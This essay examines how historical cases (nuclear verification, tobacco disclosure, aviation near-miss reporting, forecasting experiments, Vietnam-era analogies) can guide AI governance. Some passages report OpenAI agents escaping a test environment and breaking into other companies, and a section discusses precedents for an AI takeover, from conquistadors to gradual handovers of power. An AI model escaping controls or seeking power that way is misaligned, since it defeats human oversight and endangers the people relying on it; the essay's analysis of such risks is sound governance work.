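- **Thresholds.** For decades the IAEA has used the same figures for the material needed for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If it halves every year, a run one-eighth the size will produce the same model after three years, and a fixed limit will miss it.

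Inspectors enforcing missile treaties could rely on physical differences even when missiles were hard to tell apart. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which had identical first stages, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. American monitors lived beside the factory for years and could measure, weigh and, if necessary, X-ray what came out. Permitted and forbidden AI models may have no physical differences to inspect.

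A critic writing for NIPP calls applying arms control to AI a category error, because treaties count and cap weapons while AI is a general capability that countries build from chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a fair objection to copying the missile treaties, but it has less force against the IAEA's inspections, which were designed for an industry with mostly peaceful uses. Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, make the same distinction in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026). They observe that AI researchers often treat the two kinds of verification as one. Checking that a civilian industry stays civilian and checking that a rival keeps an agreement involve different parties, rights of access and definitions of cheating.

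### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismometer readings could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could visit each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree on a number, and they had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

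Neither number came from seismology. Science can supply the odds of catching a secret test, but somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose 100 ambiguous tremors occurred in a year and ten were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three at random would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and visiting seven would raise that to 53%. (These figures are invented, and real inspectors would go to the most suspicious places first.) A government that dreaded being caught might be deterred by a 27% chance, while a hostile senator could object that 53% is little better than a coin toss.

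In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, uses this episode to explain why agreements on AI will be hard to check. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size and to let a joint body monitor it. To confirm the size of a run, the monitors might ask how many chips a company has, how it connects them and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. The Soviet Union similarly feared in 1963 that inspectors looking for earthquakes would learn military secrets.

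Political scientists had already described this trade-off for weapons. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technology does not always make arms control easier, because the information that confirms compliance can also give the other side a military advantage. Daley thinks AI makes this worse. A monitor with good AI could combine routine compliance records with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements to work out when a rival's next model was due. It could also store the records and reanalyse them years later with better tools.

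Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying shares less information, which leaves its rival less sure that the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better detection technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

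The test-ban talks support only part of this. They show that politicians set the standard of proof and that fear of spying limits access. But American negotiators, who had asked for up to 20 inspections a year in 1961, lowered their demand to seven partly because seismology had improved. Better detection narrowed the gap because seismometers work from far away and reveal little except explosions. For AI, satellites can find a large data centre and help estimate its power supply, but they cannot show what it is computing, so better monitoring is more likely to require access to the inside. Daley's loop is therefore a greater danger for AI than it was for nuclear tests, although no AI agreement has yet tested it.

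Daley proposes designing the monitoring to reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and to let the country check what the monitors collected. Missile inspections under New START, the treaty that expired in 2026, used a simple version of this. The host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Cryptography may be able to do something similar for computing. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would hold up against a determined state.

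Monitors also need to catch violations quickly. Turning diverted nuclear material into a bomb takes time, and inspectors plan their visits around that delay. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they can punish the developer but cannot undo the result. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed beforehand.

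All this assumes that both countries want the agreement. Daley says that no method of checking can create that desire. If a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would gain by hiding its progress and have no reason to give warning of it.

### Doing the technical work early

Panda and McKeon think domestic and international politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. They still advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

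The later history of the test ban supports them. In 1976, with no complete ban in sight, an international Group of Scientific Experts began to work out how a worldwide network of seismometers could operate and ran large trials of its ideas. When governments finally negotiated a comprehensive ban in the 1990s, much of the design was ready. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974, which limited the size of tests.

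The scientists' preparation was useful even though it did not produce a political settlement. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 has still not taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. But the monitoring network exists, and it detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

Twenty years is far too long for AI. Daley suggests short rounds of testing in which laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and government agencies find out what a method can detect, how quickly, and what information it leaks. They could begin separately or unofficially. Perry World House thinks rivals may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other uses, which would give them a limited place to start.

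Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, and the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Each step made the next seem less outrageous. But the incomplete version could become permanent. In the 1990s the IAEA could introduce some improvements by a majority vote, and these spread quickly, while changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and never reached every country. A first agreement on AI would become outdated much faster, so it would need to give somebody the power to change the computing threshold without negotiating a new treaty.

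### Tobacco, oil and the California law

LaRoche and Panda argue that domestic rules are the more urgent task. One reason to take this view seriously is that a government can regulate its own companies without a rival's consent. California is the clearest example of historical cases informing such rules. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

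The report uses the internet to argue that early design decisions are hard to reverse. The internet's designers built it for researchers who trusted one another, and engineers have been adding security ever since. Vermeer draws a similar lesson from the same case, that regulators can change a technology most easily while it is new, but by the time they understand its effects, changing it has become expensive.

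The California group's report cites tobacco and oil companies as examples of companies that knew more than the public about the dangers of their products. Cigarette makers had evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused cancer, but they disputed it in public for decades, until lawsuits brought out their internal documents. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company cast doubt on such predictions. The group concluded that governments should require AI companies to disclose what they know about risks, protect employees who speak up, and make it easier for outsiders to test the companies' claims.

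The group treated these industries as partial comparisons and did not argue for or against any particular bill. Both cases show that companies can hide serious dangers for decades, but because the cases are famous for concealment, they don't show how often it happens. Evidence that concealment is possible may be enough to justify a disclosure rule. Publishing a safety plan costs an AI company little compared with training, so the rule could be worth having even if concealment is uncommon. A ban or a licensing system would cost more and would need better evidence.

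In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. There is good evidence that the report influenced the law. The text of SB 53 names the expert group and repeats some of its principles, and lawmakers added the main disclosure rules in July, a few weeks after the report came out.

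It is much harder to show that the historical cases mattered. SB 1047, from the same senator, Scott Wiener, had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection before the experts were appointed. The report's most likely effect was to make these measures acceptable to a governor who had rejected them as part of a stricter bill, and it might have done so without discussing tobacco. Where SB 53 departed from the report, it was weaker. The report described outside evaluation as essential to transparency, but the law only requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

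### Reporting the near misses

Aviation suggests another improvement. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

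The American aviation regulator responded by creating a system for reporting near misses. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty for it.

SB 53 requires much less. Most of its incident categories apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred, so they would not cover an AI equivalent of the United crew's close call. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into other companies, nobody was injured, so the law might not have required a report unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

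Airlines had a strong reason to share such warnings, because they fly similar aircraft to the same airports and a crash at one airline frightens passengers of the others. AI companies use similar training methods, so learning about one company's near miss would probably help the others. But a detailed report could reveal how a company trains its models, or show attackers a weakness it has not yet fixed. A body that, like NASA, cannot punish companies and must remove identifying details could collect reports that companies would hesitate to send to a regulator or to one another.

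## How reliable are comparisons with the past?

Earlier institutions such as the IAEA can guide people who govern AI only if the comparison leads to better judgements than they would reach without it. Researchers have come close to testing this in two studies. In one experiment, experts predicted how conflicts would end, with and without comparing them to earlier conflicts. In a later tournament, forecasters predicted the progress of AI.

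### An experiment with eight conflicts

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong suspected that people who reason from history usually think of one case that supports what they already expect, then stop looking. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on the record of Milford Haven, a Welsh oil port that had not operated long enough to show whether it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

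Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether a more orderly search would help. Their 2004 working paper of the same name describes the procedure in full. An administrator writes a short, neutral account of the situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the situation, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the possible outcomes each case suggests. The administrator then applies a fixed rule to derive the forecast, normally taking the outcome suggested by the case that the expert rated most similar.

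Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already happened. Experts chose among three to six possible outcomes. The researchers excluded answers from anyone who recognised a conflict.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
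| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries' dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The procedure cut the average error by about a fifth, although its forecasts were still wrong more often than right. Forecasts were right 56% of the time when experts recalled two or more analogies, compared with 38% when they recalled only one. When experts with two or more analogies also knew the closest one first-hand, accuracy was 60%, but that is based on only 23 forecasts. Long experience of managing conflicts did not improve accuracy.

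The fixed rule also did better than the experts' own judgement. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted his or her own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Experts' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a related study, experts were right in 28% of the forecasts they felt sure about and 41% of those they felt unsure about.

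Eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. When people tried the procedure but could think of no analogy, Green and Armstrong counted them as unaided experts. Those people were right 34% of the time, so including them in the procedure's results would lower its average to roughly 42%.

AI strategists have a harder task than these experts did. Pay disputes and takeover bids happen every year, and many people have lived through several, but nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI. Hardly anyone alive took part in the decisions about the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Someone who reasons about AI from the bomb alone is in much the same position as the experts with one analogy or only second-hand knowledge, who were right less than 40% of the time.

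### Did base rates mislead the forecasters?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the rest were mostly experts in those fields. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another.

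By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

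| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Together, these four results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1, roughly as much as a single result would. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent. Better language models lay behind all four, so once one result occurred, the others became much more likely. This is modest evidence for trusting the experts more on AI, and other contests are evidence against doing so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting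 contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran on similar tests from 2021. Forecasters again expected too little progress, and AI experts expected even less.

One explanation is that superforecasters rely on base rates, and most fields change slowly. Some teams in the tournament argued that bold predictions about AI had failed before. Two results on climate technology fit this explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much machinery would be built to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts again overshot by more. The superforecasters predicted less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI.

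Base rates explain the gap between the groups better than the error both groups made. The AI experts knew the technology, yet on average they gave the actual results only a one-in-four chance. Reliance on the past also cannot be the whole problem, because individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules over the 38 questions, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so the rules' success does not show that they would have predicted AI's test scores. For the Olympiad, there was no trend to extend because no AI had ever won a medal.

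Forecasters who wanted to rely on history in 2022 therefore had to choose between two genuine records. The record of broken promises about AI suggested slow progress, while the recent record of test scores and computing power suggested fast progress.

The tournament provides even less evidence about the long-term questions that AI strategists care about most. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe. AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. If humanity survives, that will barely favor the superforecasters, because they gave survival a 99.6% chance and the experts gave it 97%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. Forecasters have more to work with on natural plagues. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* observes that centuries of records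 suggest a rate of about 25% per century for the kind of plague the tournament asked about. Forecasters can start from that figure and adjust it for modern medicine, but they have no such record for AI.

### How leaders chose their analogies over Vietnam

Officials in a crisis rarely compare cases as carefully as Green and Armstrong's experts did. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to examine how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to fight in Vietnam. Three earlier events influenced them most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In Korea, from 1950, the United States defended the South against invasion. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French.

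*Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." It explains that such a comparison is so powerful because it gives a leader an account of what the problem is, how much is at stake, whether acting is right and whether it will work, all from a single familiar story and before anyone has studied the country in question.

The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who use historical analogies typically have a conclusion they want to reach. A sceptic could say the same of Johnson, that he had already decided to fight and chose Munich to justify it. Khong's best evidence against this is the level of force Johnson chose. Munich was a reason to resist, but it gave no guidance on how much force to use. In 1965 Johnson rejected both withdrawal and the heaviest bombing his generals proposed. Korea explains the restraint, because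 China had entered that war when American troops approached its border, and Johnson's advisers feared it would do so again. An analogy picked only for public relations would be unlikely to fit the chosen level of force so well.

The advisers also held on to their analogies when colleagues objected. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich. George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, pointed out in 1964 that in Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government and against an open invasion. None of this was true of Vietnam. Ball thought the French defeat was the better comparison. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Johnson a memo that listed differences between France in 1954 and the United States in 1965 and concluded that the analogy was not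 useful.

Bundy's memo shows that paying attention to differences does not by itself keep people from being misled by analogies. He examined the unwelcome analogy closely and concluded that it fit poorly, but the welcome ones had not been examined as closely.

Khong suggests that the Munich analogy has lasted partly because nobody can check its premise that Hitler would have backed down or lost quickly if Britain had stood firm. A leader who invokes Munich can therefore take for granted that a firm response works. Comparisons between the AI race and the Manhattan Project can work the same way if they assume that Germany, which decided against an all-out effort in 1942, would otherwise have built the bomb first.

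Khong also says that historical analogies have generally misled policymakers. That is harder to establish, because scholars study disastrous decisions more than uneventful ones. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn the group towards a blockade. An estimate of how often analogies mislead would have to include such cases.

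### Neustadt and May's lists

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials at Harvard to use history better. They assumed that officials would keep using analogies whatever scholars advised, so *Thinking in Time* (1986) offered quick ways to check them. In their method, officials should list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume before discussing any precedent. They should then list how the precedent resembles the present and how it differs. War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes the aim as slowing the "plunge toward action". Like George, Neustadt and May also warned against relying on one analogy.

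The lists are most useful for a specific decision. Suppose an American official in late 2026 is considering an international inspectorate for the data centres that train the largest AI models, and someone proposes the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy as a guide. The official could fill in the first three lists for both 1946 and 2026.

| | Atomic energy, early 1946 | AI, late 2026 |
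|---|---|---|
| Known | The bomb works, and only the United States has it | Leading models can find and exploit software flaws, and several companies have such models |
| Unclear | When the Soviet Union will have a bomb | How fast AI is speeding up AI research, and how hard China's government is trying to reach AGI first |
| Presumed | The monopoly will last for many years, and "denatured" fuel is safe to share | Dangerous models will go on needing very large data centres, and a small lead could become permanent |

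Both presumptions of 1946 turned out to be false. Some American scientists doubted each of them at the time, so an official who had written them down and asked who disagreed could have learned of those doubts. The presumption about data centres should be questioned in the same way, because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If small facilities can soon produce dangerous models, inspections of large data centres will miss them.

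The official then lists the similarities. Uranium and advanced chips both come from few suppliers, civilian industry wants both, and in each case both sides fear that the other has a secret project. The main differences are that a thief can copy a finished model, a training run leaves no residue, and private companies own the technology. These differences don't rule out an inspectorate, but each suggests a change to the plan. Inspectors would have to act before training ends and check calculations as well as count chips, and the companies would have to take part in the negotiations.

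Neustadt and May also ask what new evidence would change a decision, a question they took from the American swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died, officials remembered the pandemic of 1918, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole country. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, put the question to his colleagues, with examples such as where outbreaks occurred or how mild they were, but they never settled on an answer. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that did not come, then stopped when some of them developed a rare paralysis. For the inspectorate, one answer would be finding a dangerous model trained in a small, undeclared facility.

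Nobody seems to have tested these lists the way Green and Armstrong tested theirs. Their experiment gives the lists some indirect support, since its experts also wrote down likenesses and differences. But the experiment used a fixed rule that prevented experts from ignoring what they had written, whereas a president can ignore the lists.

### Which past does AI belong to?

Any event belongs to many reference classes, and the classes can give very different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It matters little when the obvious classes agree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped design a school curriculum in Israel, and his team expected to finish its proposal within 18 to 30 months. He asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years.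 Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had not used what he knew about those earlier teams in his own estimate.

Using the record of similar cases in this way is called taking the outside view. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether it could work for advanced AI.

Hanson grouped AI with the two great accelerations of the economy, the arrival of farming and the industrial revolution. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 280-fold the first time and 60-fold the second, and another acceleration like these would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected this enormous change to be spread across the whole economy. No single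 farm or factory had taken over the world, because others copied the new methods and traded with those who had them, so he doubted that one AI project would get far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky thought that farming and industry were the wrong reference class for AI. The same kind of human brain had produced both, so they could not show what happens when the intelligence behind the inventions improves. He preferred to compare AI with the appearance of human intelligence, after which one species far surpassed all the others. An AI that could redesign itself would also use its improvements to get better at improving itself, which no farm or factory could do. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for cases like Kahneman's curriculum, where the new project resembles the old ones in nearly every way. For something with new causes, he thought people had to reason about the causes themselves and accept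 less precise conclusions.

Hanson replied that almost anyone can find a reason why their own case is special. He wanted people to explain AI with concepts that had already proved useful on other subjects, because it is too easy to invent new ones that support the conclusion one wants. This is a serious objection, since Kahneman's colleagues could also have said that their curriculum was unlike the others. But it does not show that farming and industry are the right reference class for AI. That class has only two members, and Hanson also relied on his own judgment when he chose growth rates as the feature that mattered.

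The state of AI in 2026 gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have models of similar strength, with leads of only a few months, much as Hanson would expect. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, the process Yudkowsky described. Neither observation settles whether a lead will grow once AI does most of that research.

The same two starting points came up again in 2023, when eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from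 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had a way to prove that its own reference class was the right one.

The definition of a reference class can also determine the conclusion before anyone examines the cases. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". A search for earlier alarms tends to turn up false ones, because people usually call a well-founded warning something else. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". Defining the target as a scientific warning about a physical process would lead to different cases and probably a different answer.

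One partial remedy is to use several reference classes and report how much the answer varies, as Davidson did with four classes for the arrival of AGI. Another is to identify the mechanism that the members of a class share and then check whether AI has it, which requires evidence about AI.

### Is AI too different?

A difference between AI and an earlier technology matters to a historical comparison when it breaks the link between cause and effect that the lesson depends on. Critics of historical comparison often list ways AI differs from earlier technologies, but a list alone proves little. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2016), an American think tank, notes that the differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber the similarities. If that were enough to defeat a comparison, nobody could learn from any event.

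Three features of AI seem to undermine comparisons with nuclear arms control. First, AI is software, so the controls used for uranium do not carry over to a finished model. Second, AI improves very fast, whereas the world took twelve years after Hiroshima to create the IAEA. At the pace METR has measured, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow more than 300-fold in three years, so a treaty that took three years to negotiate would come into force under conditions unlike those its negotiators had studied. Third, private firms lead AI development, whereas the diplomats of 1946 bargained over nuclear programs that their own governments controlled.

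The fourth feature, that AI can increasingly act for itself, is the most fundamental. Unlike reactors and gene-editing tools, AI systems can try to get around the rules people make for them, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their test environment. Every lesson from the history of technology also comes from cases in which people did the inventing, spying and negotiating. If AI takes over much of that work, the process that produced the historical record will no longer operate, and the record may be a poor guide even where past cases look very similar.

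Hatz answers the general objection by reviewing 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the two technologies differ, and finds that most of the works do too. But many of them use the nuclear case in ways that don't require a close similarity. They take from it concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings about approaches that failed, and examples of bold proposals that serious people once considered.

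Her reply works well for concepts. Stafford and colleagues, whose model she discusses, combined the fear that drives arms races with the uncertainty of a race for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase danger if it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner, and that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. The nuclear case inspired part of the model, but whether the model describes AI depends on what AI developers do. If it fits them badly, researchers can drop it with little loss.

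Precedents can support bold options as well. The Baruch Plan shows that a great power may at least discuss giving up a monopoly on a powerful technology, and Emery-Xu and colleagues have drawn on it to revive the idea of international control for advanced technologies. But the plan shows only that such an offer is possible. The same decade also offers precedents for bold ideas that would be dangerous to revive, including preventive war.

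The reply is weakest on warnings. Hatz writes that for this purpose the differences themselves produce insight, such as the discovery that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is worth knowing, but it comes from studying AI, and the nuclear case only provides a policy to examine. The other kind of warning, that AI planners should avoid something because it failed before, is a prediction, and it requires the two cases to be similar just as much as a prediction of success would. If AI is too different for the IAEA's successes to carry over, it may also be too different for the Baruch Plan's failure to carry over.

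The 43 works cannot show how often the nuclear comparison leads to good advice. Hatz left out works that made no recommendation for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, so a scholar who briefly reported finding nothing useful in nuclear history would probably not appear. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but Hatz does not claim to have measured how well their advice turned out. She also notes that researchers have moved from the discovery of fission to later treaties and inspections as AI has developed, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than they can study it.

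Concepts also carry assumptions. In a 2023 review, Matthijs Maas collected 55 metaphors for AI, from a brain to an alien mind, and argued that the choice of metaphor can shape policy before anyone debates a rule. An official who thinks of AI as a weapon will look for rival states and stockpiles, while one who thinks of it as electricity will look for factories that have not yet adopted it. Gibbons's complaint that nuclear comparisons misdirect AI policy is one example of this problem. Using several comparisons reduces the danger, as long as they don't all share an assumption. The ones with weapons and electricity, for example, both leave out the possibility that AI has aims of its own.

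### Precedents for an actor

If AI can act for itself, some of the most relevant history may concern people rather than technologies. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped found the AI Futures Project, proposed three conquerors as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque used a small Portuguese fleet to seize key ports around the Indian Ocean.

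Kokotajlo wanted to refute the idea that an AI would need overwhelming technology or a large share of the world's wealth to take power. The Spaniards had better weapons, but not good enough for a few hundred men to defeat an empire in open battle. They also had experience from earlier conquests and were good at exploiting local quarrels.

An obvious objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs during the war, and that many thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting on the Spanish side. Disease does not explain the Portuguese successes, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. The help from allies arguably strengthens Kokotajlo's point, because the Tlaxcalans had far more soldiers than Cortés and their own reasons for fighting, yet the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico.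 An AI that needed human help might likewise find people who expected to benefit from giving it.

Kokotajlo chose cases in which the conquerors succeeded, but other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of those who marched inland with him are known to have survived. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 into the same region eleven years later and conquered nothing. Kokotajlo's three successes are enough to show that a small group can sometimes take over a large society, which is all his argument strictly requires, but they don't show how likely this is, even for conquerors.

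Whether an AI could take power as the Spanish conquistadors did depends on what gave them their advantage. The Aztecs had never met Europeans, while developers build AI systems and can test them before release. Pizarro's men could live off the land, but an AI in 2026 needs people to power and repair its data centres. But a capable AI could run thousands of copies of itself as soon as it had the chips, whereas Spain could send only a few shiploads of soldiers at a time.

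An online catalogue from 2026, written with extensive help from an AI system, goes much further than Kokotajlo. It covers thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with similar past events. The precedents for a seizure of power include the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks, rabbits in Australia and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, five days after its board removed him. It also presents cancer as an example of something that gathers resources without intending to.

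The catalogue is mainly meant to show that fears about superintelligence extend familiar patterns, and the variety of its examples helps with that. But the number of examples doesn't measure the danger, because the catalogue leaves out the many revolts that collapsed, imported species that died out and fired executives who never returned. Rabbits, tumours and revolutionaries also succeed for different reasons, so adding more such examples does little to show that an AI would succeed.

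The most useful precedents in the catalogue are those where people handed over power gradually or in an emergency. In 1644 a Ming general opened a pass in the Great Wall to Manchu forces because he needed help against rebels, and the Manchus went on to rule China for more than 250 years. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to tax and govern large parts of India, partly through agreements with local rulers. An AI could gain power in similar ways without defeating anyone by force. These cases suggest tracking how many essential tasks a government or company could no longer do if it switched its AI systems off, since people can observe this well before any takeover.

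## How do case studies work with forecasting, monitoring and other methods?

The history of the East India Company gives governments a reason to watch how many essential tasks they could no longer do without AI. The history can't supply the number, so somebody has to count those tasks in ministries and hospitals. Case studies often help AI strategists only by suggesting what is worth knowing about AI, and researchers need another method to learn it.

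Some of those methods rely on imagination as much as measurement. A scenario describes one way the future could unfold. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), for example, follows an American AI company and its Chinese rival, mostly month by month. In a role-playing game, people play company heads, ministers or AI systems and decide what to do as events develop. Kokotajlo and his colleagues ran such games while writing *AI 2027*. Nearcasting is Holden Karnofsky's term for working out what to do on the assumption that advanced AI arrives in a world much like today's.

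| Method | Question it answers | Data | Goes out of date | Typical error | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical case study | What caused an outcome, and could it happen again? | Archives, interviews, earlier histories | The facts last for decades, but the comparison with AI may fail within months | Choosing cases for how they ended | The study of Intelsat as a model for an AGI project (2025) |
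| Technical forecasting | Where will AI be if trends continue? | Test scores, computing power, spending | Within months | Missing a change of pace | The AI Futures Project's dates for automated AI research (2026) |
| Monitoring | What can AI do now, and who has it? | Tests, incident reports, chip counts | Within weeks | Measuring what is easy to measure | British government tests of open models (2026) |
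| Expert survey | What do informed people expect? | Answers to questions | Within a year or so | Answers that depend on the wording | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (from 2025) |
| Formal model | What follows if the assumptions are true? | Equations and estimated inputs | The equations last longer than the inputs | Leaving out something important | The calculation of what a century of progress in a decade would take (2025) |
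| Scenario | How might several changes combine? | Findings from other methods, and imagination | When events leave the path | Making one path seem likelier than it is | *AI 2027* (2025) |
| Role-playing game | What might people do under pressure? | Players' decisions | When the starting situation changes | Players risk nothing real | The games behind *AI 2027* (2025) |
| Nearcasting | What should people do if advanced AI comes soon? | The present state of companies, laws and AI | Once AI visibly changes the world | Assuming that institutions stay as they are | In effect, Amodei's proposed waiting period (2026) |

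### Errors that another method can catch

A measurement of AI can be out of date within weeks, whereas a good history of the 1946 negotiations will still be good in ten years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long it had been since the best publicly available closed model reached the level of the current best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. On 4 November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

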